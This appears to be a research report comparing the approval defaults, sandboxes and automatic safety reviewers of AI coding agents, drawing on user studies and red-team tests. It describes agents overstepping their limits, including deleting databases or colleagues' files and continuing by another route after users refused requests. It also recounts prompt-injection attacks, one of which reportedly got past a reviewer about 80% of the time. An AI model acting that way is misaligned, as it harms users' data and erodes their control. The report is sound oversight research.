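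The sandbox is looser than Codex's because by default it allows network access to almost a hundred addresses. These include the main package sources for many programming languages, so the agent can install most of what it needs without interrupting the user. They also include github.com and several storage services, where an attacker could open an account, so a malicious script might still be able to send stolen data out. Cursor has separate protections that can require approval for deleting files, changing files outside the project and using the browser, even in modes that would otherwise run these actions automatically.

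On Linux systems too old for its sandbox, Cursor goes back to asking the user before it runs commands. Its cloud agents never ask before running commands. Each runs on a dedicated machine, so a mistake can't damage the user's computer, but it could still affect any outside service the agent has permission to change.

Cursor also moved existing users towards the new mode, and at least one objected. Boudreaux, who had chosen Allowlist, complained in *Run mode not respected*, a post on Cursor's forum about a version from June 2026. When the agent asked permission to run a command, the prompt included an already ticked box marked "Enable Auto-review". Approving the command with the box ticked changed the mode for every later session as well. Boudreaux argued that this violated consent and warned that companies might stop using Cursor because of it.

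A Cursor employee replied that the box was an intentional nudge but agreed that ticking it in advance did not make consent clear enough, especially for someone who had chosen Allowlist. The employee added that Auto-review allows only low-risk commands and that Cursor would remember if a user unticked the box. Cursor therefore confirmed how the box worked, but we can't tell from one post how many people changed modes without noticing. Anthropic asked users who had chosen a setting more directly, with a one-time question, and left their setting alone if they declined.

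### Visual Studio Code with Copilot

GitHub's Copilot runs in several programs, including Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's widely used code editor. Version 1.111 of the editor, released on March 9, 2026, added a menu that sets how much the agent may do in each session. GitHub (2026) listed three levels: Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot, which was still a preview. Bypass Approvals removes the approval prompts. Autopilot does the same and also answers the agent's questions, so the work doesn't stop for them.

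Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot (Preview) for AI Prompts* (2026) tested all three permission levels on a writing task in which the agent had to fetch a blog post, draft a 700-word article and check its length. At the default level, the agent stopped for approval nine times in one run and thirteen in another. The magazine then told the agent that if it found more than one code repository it could link to, it should stop and ask. Under Bypass Approvals, the agent asked and waited for an answer. Under Autopilot, it asked, received no immediate reply and made the choice itself.

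In June, trade publications reported that Microsoft had made this behaviour standard. Techzine wrote that version 1.124 "enables Autopilot by default for all users", and Neowin's *Microsoft releases Visual Studio Code 1.124 with smarter autonomous AI agents* said much the same. Neowin also quoted the apparent source, a line in Microsoft's announcement that described Autopilot as "enabled by default" and better at judging when a task was finished.

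That line probably meant only that Autopilot now appeared in everyone's menu. In March, users of the ordinary release had to turn on a setting before they could select Autopilot, while NT Compatible reported that it was already enabled in the test edition. Version 1.124 seems to have enabled it in the ordinary release too. Neowin itself described Autopilot as a level "that you can pick". GitHub (2026) reported improvements to Autopilot across versions 1.123 to 1.127, but no change to the level at which sessions start.

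Microsoft's *Your first agent session* gave the cautious level as the default in May, and its Visual Studio Code guide to permissions did the same in November. Microsoft is unlikely to have loosened the default in June and reversed the change later, because GitHub would hardly have left such a large change out of its summary. Those summer releases did, however, turn on by default tools that let agents open and read web pages in the editor's built-in browser.

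Microsoft has since renamed the levels. The default is now Manual permissions, under which common read-only commands run without a prompt and risky ones, such as deleting files, need approval. A new level, Assisted permissions, became generally available in version 1.144 on October 28, 2026. According to Microsoft's release notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a model assesses the risk of each tool call, approves the low-risk ones and leaves the rest to the user, so it can't refuse any outright. Users must select this level themselves and confirm a warning the first time.

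The cautious default has an important exception. In the Agents window, a part of the editor for managing several agents at once, users can run a session in a worktree, a separate working copy of the project that stops agents from overwriting each other's edits. According to Visual Studio Code, worktree sessions always use "Allow all", which removes the prompts. A worktree doesn't stop a command from reaching the rest of the machine. Preventing that requires a sandbox, which in Visual Studio Code is still a preview feature that users must turn on. Someone who chooses a worktree to keep their work tidy may therefore have neither prompts nor a sandbox.

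When its sandbox is on, Copilot can run sandboxed commands without asking, even if the user has written a rule that requires approval for them. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that the sandbox allows outbound network access by default. A user who turns it on and changes nothing else limits the agent's access to files but may lose some of the prompts that would have revealed a command sending data out. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* explains that the sandbox applies only to shell commands and the programs they start, while the agent's built-in tools rely on separate permission checks.

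### Open-source agents and Google

Two open-source agents have made opposite choices about the sandbox. Zed, a code editor with its own agent, turned its sandbox on for all users in release 1.14. The sandbox limits where terminal commands can write and which network addresses they can reach. Zed presented the change as a way to avoid both the tedium of approving every action and the risk that letting the agent act without approval will wreck the machine. Zed's *Tool Permissions* explains that users can still make the agent ask before it runs a command, and that their answer can apply once or permanently.

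Kilo Code, an agent that runs inside Visual Studio Code, leaves its sandbox off by default. If a user turns it on, the sandbox restricts what the agent can change but not what it can read, so the agent can still read passwords stored on the machine. The sandbox also restricts network access unless the user turns that restriction off, which makes it harder for the agent to send those passwords anywhere.

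There is less evidence about Google, and one personal blog is not enough to place it in a comparison of defaults. The blog post, Vayghan's *Understanding the Terminal Sandbox for AI Agents*, describes a sandbox in what appears to be the command-line version of Antigravity, Google's coding agent. Turning on the sandbox blocks network access unless the user chooses otherwise.

### The defaults side by side

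The table gives the settings of agents running on the user's own machine, before the user or an administrator changes them. The last column gives the date of the evidence.

| Agent | Who approves | Sandbox | Network | Business accounts | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, interactive | Automatic reviewer | Off | Open, subject to the reviewer | Same, but Manual under the HIPAA configuration | November 2026 (sandbox: July) |
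| Claude Code, unattended | Nobody; actions that need approval fail | Off | Only with approval in advance | Same | November 2026 (sandbox: July) |
| Codex | User | On | Off for commands; web search uses an index | Same, within limits that administrators set | September 2026 (sandbox and network: June) |
| Cursor, in its recommended mode | Automatic reviewer, for what the sandbox can't handle; sometimes the user | On for shell commands | Open to a list of common addresses | Same, unless the team sets its own rules | July 2026 |
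| Visual Studio Code with Copilot | User | Off | Open once the user approves | Same, unless the organisation sets another default | November 2026 |
| The same, in a worktree | Nobody | Off | Open | Organisation can require the sandbox | November 2026 |

Anthropic is the only one of the four companies that has removed user approval for routine actions without turning on a sandbox. Cursor has removed most user approvals but relies first on a sandbox and then on a reviewer. OpenAI has kept both user approval and the sandbox. Microsoft has kept user approval and left the sandbox off, except in worktree sessions, which by default have no user approval and no sandbox.

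These differences change what happens in the earlier example of `npm install`. If the project does not yet list the package, Codex and Copilot ask the user by default, and in Claude Code the reviewer decides. In Cursor's recommended mode, the installation can usually start at once, without the user or the reviewer checking it, because npm's package registry is on the list of permitted addresses. If the package is malicious, the sandbox limits what it can read, change and contact. In a Copilot worktree session, the installation also starts at once, but nothing confines it.

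Windows users may get less protection than the table suggests. Codex has its own sandbox for Windows. The sandboxes in Claude Code and Zed work there only through Microsoft's Linux environment, Microsoft calls the Windows version of its own sandbox experimental, and Kilo Code has none for Windows. With these products, a programmer who works directly in Windows depends more on the person or model that approves the agent's actions.

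Companies also removed prompts and added safeguards in different orders. Anthropic offered its reviewer for five months before making it the default. Cursor withdrew "Ask Every Time" a week before it released Auto-review, but it already had a sandbox and left users a way to restore the old behaviour. Microsoft offered Bypass Approvals and Autopilot more than seven months before its own reviewer became generally available, but users had to select them and confirm a warning. The worktree session is again the exception, because choosing a separate copy of the project removes the prompts without adding a reviewer or sandbox.

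## Why do users approve almost everything, and how does that affect what makers choose?

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. It argued that such a high rate suggests many users click "yes" by reflex, and gave this as a reason to let an automatic reviewer decide instead.

We can't tell from the approval rate alone whether users are paying attention. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who reads every request and refuses only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of them, almost the same as a user who approves everything without reading. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it sees. Claude Code's users refuse a larger share, although the requests differ between the two products. To judge whether users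 are paying attention, we need to know how they respond to dangerous requests.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they clearly read some of what it shows them. But a plan gives them more to object to. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users therefore probably reject many plans simply because the plans are bad.

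Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, and Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either tried that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% includes people who did so once for something harmless. The rules that users write are more worrying. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command for a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

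OpenAI saw the same habit among its own staff. A sizeable minority let Codex run any command beginning with `python`. Trębacz and colleagues found a settings file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts Codex in bypass mode.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

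Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With so many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. The setting is a bigger problem, because the testers were working on someone else's artificial project and could not lose a file or a job through a careless "yes". They may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a paid study could do real damage. Knowing that someone was evaluating them might have made them more careful, but it might also have made them hurry.

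Anthropic also wanted to change its default, and it published the result in the post announcing the change. The post includes no examples of the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands near the start and 5% later. This drop fits approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many prompts. Part of it could also be because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. But fatigue within the session can't explain why testers caught so few dangerous commands near the start. Either they arrived with the habit of clicking "yes", or they couldn't tell that the commands were dangerous, or they didn't care.

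Real users are probably more careful with their own work than the testers were, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss about 59% of them.

Users did much better in an independent experiment in a different setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions were overeager, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the overeager ones.

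Yan's participants had an easier task than a programmer does. Each request described the action in plain language, and there were only 18, too few to wear anyone out. More than a third were overeager, which gave participants a reason to stay alert, whereas a programmer may see hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one. Yan's result therefore shows that people can judge requests when they understand them and expect some to be bad, but it doesn't measure how often programmers catch dangerous commands in ordinary work.

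### What developers say they do

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They recruited through social media, referrals and a paid research platform, and discarded about two thirds of the responses as incomplete, rushed or suspicious. Of those who remained, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

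Developers who were careful about code were not much more careful about actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that code is easier to check because it stays on the screen and the developer can return to it. To judge a command, a developer has to predict its effects in the middle of other work, and those effects may never appear in the code.

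Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more carelessly. Developers who worked on systems where a failure could injure someone also reported approving more actions without close review, for six of the seven types of action.

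These figures are self-reported, and the 61% would include a developer who reads every deletion request but approves web searches without looking. That might be a sensible way to work.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, looked more closely at how people divide their attention. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and used the interviews to design a survey, which drew 115 responses, 107 of them covering permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that checking everything would mean a click "every 10 seconds", which would cancel out the time the agent saved.

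Most respondents said they saved their attention for important requests. About 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected ones. In addition, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never give it administrator rights.

A high approval rate would be nothing to worry about if people really did this, but Anthropic's testers approved commands that should have set off this kind of alarm. People may overestimate their vigilance, or the testers might have been more careful with their own files. Salerno and colleagues' respondents were volunteers, many from professional networks and online communities, so they may also have cared about permissions more than most users do.

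Some users do check commands. In *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user who always watched commands closely reported that the editor had switched itself to automatic review and then run a command that deleted a database. This is one person's account of what may be a bug, but removing the prompt takes a working safeguard away from such a user.

Even when users refuse a request, they can't always be sure the agent will comply. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex then stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

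### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users give Claude Code more freedom but also interrupt it more, according to Anthropic data from early 2026 described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with roughly 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rise from about 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users leave it alone until something looks wrong.

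So experienced users seem less negligent than their settings suggest. The increase in automatic approval may also be partly due to people adjusting a strict default to their taste, or to keen users staying longer.

Watching an agent work protects against different problems than approving each action does. It works well when the agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, but badly when one command deletes a database in a second or when the user is away. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents said they interrupted or redirected the agent while it worked, but 40% said they sometimes let it run with little monitoring.

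### What a strict default is worth to its maker

A strict default loses the maker sales and may prevent few incidents. When Anthropic introduced its reviewer, *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the old default "purposefully conservative" but acknowledged that users could not start a large task and walk away. Strict defaults hinder users more as agents improve. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) writes for Anthropic that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run at once. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, describing Cursor's sandbox in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, write that approval fatigue also gets worse because engineers running several agents must keep switching between the agents' approval prompts.

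For a rough estimate of the benefit, suppose that approval prompts, like the invented safeguard discussed earlier, cost the maker $60 per customer each year and would prevent $400 of expected loss if everyone saw them and read them perfectly. If a quarter of sessions run in bypass mode and users catch 13.6% of dangerous commands in the rest, the prompts prevent only about 10% of that loss, or about $41. That is less than the $60 they cost, so even a maker that bore the whole loss itself would save money by dropping them.

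If users instead caught 60% of dangerous commands, as Yan's participants did, the prompts would prevent $180 of loss, and a maker that bore more than a third of the loss would keep them. Whether removing the prompts is sensible or takes away real protection depends heavily on how many dangerous commands real users catch. The only large measurement of this comes from a company that wanted to remove the prompts.

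Users who switch to bypass mode to escape the prompts can also end up less safe than under a looser default, because neither a person nor a model is checking the agent's actions. Anthropic says that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted automatic review because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. Gusto is a customer that Anthropic chose to feature, but its reasoning applies to any company whose staff can change their own settings. A maker can therefore improve safety by loosening its default, at least for users who would otherwise have used bypass mode.

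The same change may make things worse for users who do read the prompts. Anthropic's engineers acknowledged in March that moving from careful manual approval to their reviewer is "arguably a regression". In the August announcement, Anthropic still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. A single default has to serve both users who read the prompts and those who don't, and a maker will tend to choose whichever default suits the larger or more profitable group.

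An approval prompt that nobody reads may still have value to the maker, because a user who clicked "yes" looks responsible for what happened next. If the maker's automatic reviewer allows the action instead, the user has a better case for blaming the maker. Automatic review could therefore increase the maker's share of the loss, which would give the maker more reason to make the reviewer work well.

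### Could makers improve the prompts instead?

Users are inattentive partly because of how makers designed the prompts. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found that most approval prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line. A user may recognise `python3 setup.py` as a routine installation command, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that showed the command but not what it would do to the files, so approving each command doesn't guarantee safety. In 80 (28%), the user had let actions run automatically. That share is not far from the share of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode, so the reports don't show that bypass mode is especially dangerous.

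Microsoft faced a similar problem with Windows Vista, which asked for approval before any change to the system. Fathi reported in *User Account Control* (2008) that people using administrator accounts at home approved 89% of these prompts, and some expert users had switched them off. In one laboratory study, only 13% of participants could explain in detail why a prompt had appeared. With redesigned prompts that named the software's publisher and where the file came from, 83% could. Microsoft didn't report whether the clearer prompts also led people to refuse harmful requests more often.

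Clearer information might lead developers to review coding agents' actions more closely. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines of code changed, were less likely to approve sensitive actions without close review. Diffs may give developers something concrete to check, or careful developers may be more likely to look at diffs.

There is less evidence that reducing the number of prompts makes people read the remaining ones. After a Vista update, the share of sessions with any prompt fell from 50% to 33%, but users approved 91% of prompts, slightly more than before. The remaining requests may have been more legitimate. Microsoft still went on to reduce prompts further. Its *User Account Control (UAC)* explains that Windows 7 would, by default, no longer ask when users changed Windows settings themselves, so that they could concentrate on requests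 from other programs.

Yan's experiment also tested whether fewer prompts help. In one group, a model approved the actions it considered safe and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven overeager ones. These participants blocked 54% of the overeager actions, no better than the 60% in the group asked about every action. In another group, participants first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They saw about eleven prompts each and blocked only 40%. They postponed the decision in 81% of the rules by choosing "ask", and when the agent did ask, they approved two thirds of the overeager actions. Nobody in the study saw enough prompts to become very tired, so it can't rule out that fewer prompts would help programmers who see hundreds. But Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even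 early in a session, which also suggests that fewer prompts would not help much.

A sandbox reduces the number of prompts without depending on anyone's attention. Running commands in a sandbox without asking cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, according to an Anthropic figure cited by Wang and colleagues. Betts and colleagues found that Cursor's agents stopped 40% less often in a sandbox. In an illustrative sample from OpenAI's use of Codex, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The independent developer Simon Willison agreed in August 2026 that constant approval prompts don't keep people safe. But Anthropic's claims about resisting prompt injection did not persuade him to rely on its reviewer. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

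Sandboxes don't remove the problem completely. The remaining 720 actions in OpenAI's sample would each have interrupted the user, and many such requests were for ordinary actions such as fetching a web page. Trębacz and colleagues say that frustration with these interruptions led people to switch to full access, which also removed the sandbox.

Developers want visibility and control as well as reliability. Wu and colleagues asked what would make them willing to grant agents more autonomy and received 175 usable answers. Two thirds mentioned reliability, such as getting the work right and checking it. 35% wanted to see what the agent was doing and why, 34% wanted limits on what it could do, and 19% wanted ways to contain or undo its mistakes. In all, 59% mentioned at least one of the last three. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 82% said they would be more willing to grant permission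 in an isolated environment, 58% wanted lasting records of the agent's activity, and 56% wanted finer control over what it could reach.

These answers suggest that makers could sell more autonomy by building better limits. But developers were describing what they would like, without having to give up money or speed for it. Anthropic's engineers called sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation. An automatic reviewer needs almost no setup and lets the agent keep using the network, so it is easier to sell, whether or not it prevents more harm.

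## How well do automatic reviewers stop harmful actions?

Automatic reviewers block most plainly dangerous actions. They do much worse when an ordinary-looking action breaks a limit the user had in mind but never stated, or when the harm lies in code the reviewer doesn't read. Published miss rates range from under 1% to 93%, largely because researchers counted very different actions as harmful.

### How Claude Code reviews an action

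Most of Claude Code's actions never reach its reviewer. As Anthropic explained in March 2026, actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without review, as do actions that match one of the user's narrower rules. Edits to files inside the project also skip review, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

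The reviewer works in two stages. First, a model that has been told to block when in doubt gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action. If it answers no, the action runs. If it answers yes, the same model considers the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. This limits the slow, expensive reasoning to the few actions flagged in the first stage.

The model checks each action against a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, then the user's request. In March the block list had more than twenty rules, including ones against sending internal data outside the company, switching off logging and deploying to a live website. By November, Anthropic's documentation listed more than forty kinds of blocked action. A request counts as permission only for what it names, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

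The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It removes the results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. If a hidden instruction leads the agent to send out the project's passwords, the reviewer receives the command but not the instruction, and it has enough reason to block the command because the user never mentioned the destination address.

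This protection means that when the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. But when Anthropic also gave the reviewer the agent's prose and the tool results, it became worse at catching overeager actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest of these, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

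A separate program also scans web pages, files and other tool results for prompt injection before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if it finds something suspicious. When the agent hands part of a task to a second agent, the reviewer checks the instructions, each action the second agent takes, and the finished work.

### How Codex and Cursor differ

Codex's automatic reviewer checks only requests to go beyond the sandbox, such as to reach the network or edit files outside the project, according to OpenAI's May 2026 guide, *Auto-review*. A command that stays inside the sandbox runs without review, even if it ruins the user's files.

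Codex's reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's does. It gets the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls, and it can run read-only checks, though it rarely does. So it can find out where a job number came from, but an attacker's text can also reach it.

The reviewer also assesses how much damage an action could do. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough. After three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, Codex stops the agent's current turn.

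Trębacz and colleagues report a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. The automatic reviewer checked the 720 actions that went beyond the sandbox, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, so users faced 3 interruptions instead of 720.

The snapshot shows how rarely the reviewer interrupts, but not how often it is right. Even if all seven denials were correct, the snapshot would look the same whether the reviewer caught 90% of harmful requests and missed about one, or caught only 10% and missed 63.

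Cursor's reviewer handles only the actions that the allowlist and the sandbox don't, and it can read files in the project before it decides. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give the example of a command that runs a Python script, which could be safe or dangerous depending on the script's contents. They also write that Auto-review is now the default for new users, which is what Cursor meant by "recommended default".

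### What the makers have measured

In March 2026, Anthropic tested its reviewer on 10,000 tool calls by its own staff, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. The table shows how the second stage changed the results.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data-theft attempts missed |
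|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic therefore accepted more than twice as many misses to get rid of nearly all the false blocks. Whether that was a good trade depends on how rare harmful actions are. If ten in every 10,000 actions are overeager, the second stage removes about 810 false blocks and lets through about one more overeager action. A false block usually only makes the agent retry, but 810 retries add a lot of delay, so the trade is reasonable unless the extra overeager action does serious damage. We would also expect a company to make this trade if its customers notice every false block and almost no misses.

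Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number". It comes from only 52 cases, so with sampling error alone, the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might have treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

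The August figures look better. In the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the reviewer blocked 89.0% of the planted commands, and Anthropic reports that it did equally well early and late in a session. The testers refused only six commands that the reviewer had approved, so having them check everything it approved would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic described the planted commands as "clearly dangerous" but didn't say how many different ones it used. If it repeated a small number many times, the 89% is a less reliable estimate for other commands than it would be if each of the 1,053 trials had used a different one.

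OpenAI's figures, from April 2026, are similar. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of artificial prompt-injection attacks that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload files. When they included attacks that deleted or altered data, the denial rate for prompt-injection attacks fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer judged most of the additional misses not serious enough to block, and that they often agreed. They don't give the number of cases. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's own users had approved.

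According to Gomes and McPeak, Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Cursor has not published how often the reviewer misses harmful actions, although it tested the reviewer on artificial dangerous cases and on 6,122 labelled actions, cut down from about twelve hours of its developers' sessions. It also repeated each test to look for inconsistent decisions, which usually meant that the reviewer's instructions were unclear.

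### Tests with simulated attackers

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

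The reviewer now caught about half of those unseen attacks that it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, including some that Anthropic had studied, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because of those studied attacks, the 7% slightly understates how often the reviewer would miss new ones. If it had also started out missing 12% of the unseen attacks, it would now miss about 8% of them. Anthropic warns that the attacks were deliberately harsh and that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

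Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex, using the versions available in July 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 prompt-injection scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

| | With an automatic reviewer | In bypass mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (three recent Claude models) | 0% | 0.09% on average |
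| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even in bypass mode, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to stop, and we can learn very little about it from these results. The Codex results are more useful for judging a reviewer. Codex's reviewer cut successful attacks by about 70%, well short of the 99.3% in OpenAI's own tests. The two sets of attacks were different, and some of Trajectory Labs' attacks may have succeeded without triggering a review.

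Several features of the comparison limit what buyers can learn from it. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, so it didn't test the protections in either company's browser extension. Anthropic says the results are best seen as a measurement of the models, and notes that OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before publication. The comparison also used only 72 scenarios, so a product that fails on 4% of such scenarios could have passed them all by luck.

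The scenarios were also fixed. Trajectory Labs had developed them against an older Claude model, whereas a real attacker can keep trying until something works against the current one. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who reports that it got past the reviewer about 80% of the time. Willison published this on August 27, less than three weeks after Anthropic announced that none of the 720 attempts had succeeded. One successful attack doesn't show how often attacks succeed in general, but it does show that zero successes in those 720 attempts didn't prove the problem was solved.

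### Do real sessions go wrong less often?

Anthropic's most direct evidence comes from real sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review.

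This comparison doesn't show that automatic review made sessions safer. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what else the safety systems flagged. For example, the two modes could be equally safe, with serious harm in 63 of 100,000 sessions in each. If the systems caught all the harmful sessions but flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 automatically reviewed ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged or graded.

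Automatic review was not yet the default, so users also chose their own mode. In March, Anthropic had advised them to keep reviewing changes to important live systems themselves. If they did, the sessions that could do the most damage would mostly have been manual.

The grading may also have favoured automatic review. Anthropic had found that its reviewer's typical mistake was to treat an action as approved when the user had not agreed to it. A grading model that made the same mistake would have recorded those misses as actions the user had requested, and the 2.4% would have excluded them.

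The gap between the two modes appeared at every level of severity and is consistent with the experiment on testers. Automatic review is probably safer than the inattentive clicking it mostly replaces, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

### When the user never stated the rule

The worst results for automatic reviewers come from Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 tasks in which the agent had to cancel jobs, restart services or delete old files and branches. An answer key for each task listed what the agent was allowed to change, and any attempt to change something else was out of scope.

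The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code (13 of 24), 80% in Qwen Code (28 of 35) and 93% in Codex (78 of 84). They also blocked many actions that the answer key allowed. The table compares the two kinds of error.

| | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 46% | 37% |
| Qwen Code | 20% | 31% |
| Codex | 7% | 10% |

A useful reviewer should block far more of the first kind than the second. Two of the three reviewers blocked slightly more of the second, and none of the three showed a difference larger than chance could explain.

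This is because the reviewers mostly had no way to know the rules. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the user didn't mention whose files they were. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read.

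Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, for example that the agent could delete only Alex's files, from one component, in the development environment. They gave the reviewers the same actions again, with and without the added sentence.

| | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
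| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, whereas making a reviewer stricter usually reduces one and increases the other. The agents also proposed no out-of-scope actions when they repeated all the tasks with the limits stated. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports the same effect in Claude Code, which took no overeager actions when the request spelled out what it was allowed to do, but did so in 17.1% of the same scenarios without that statement.

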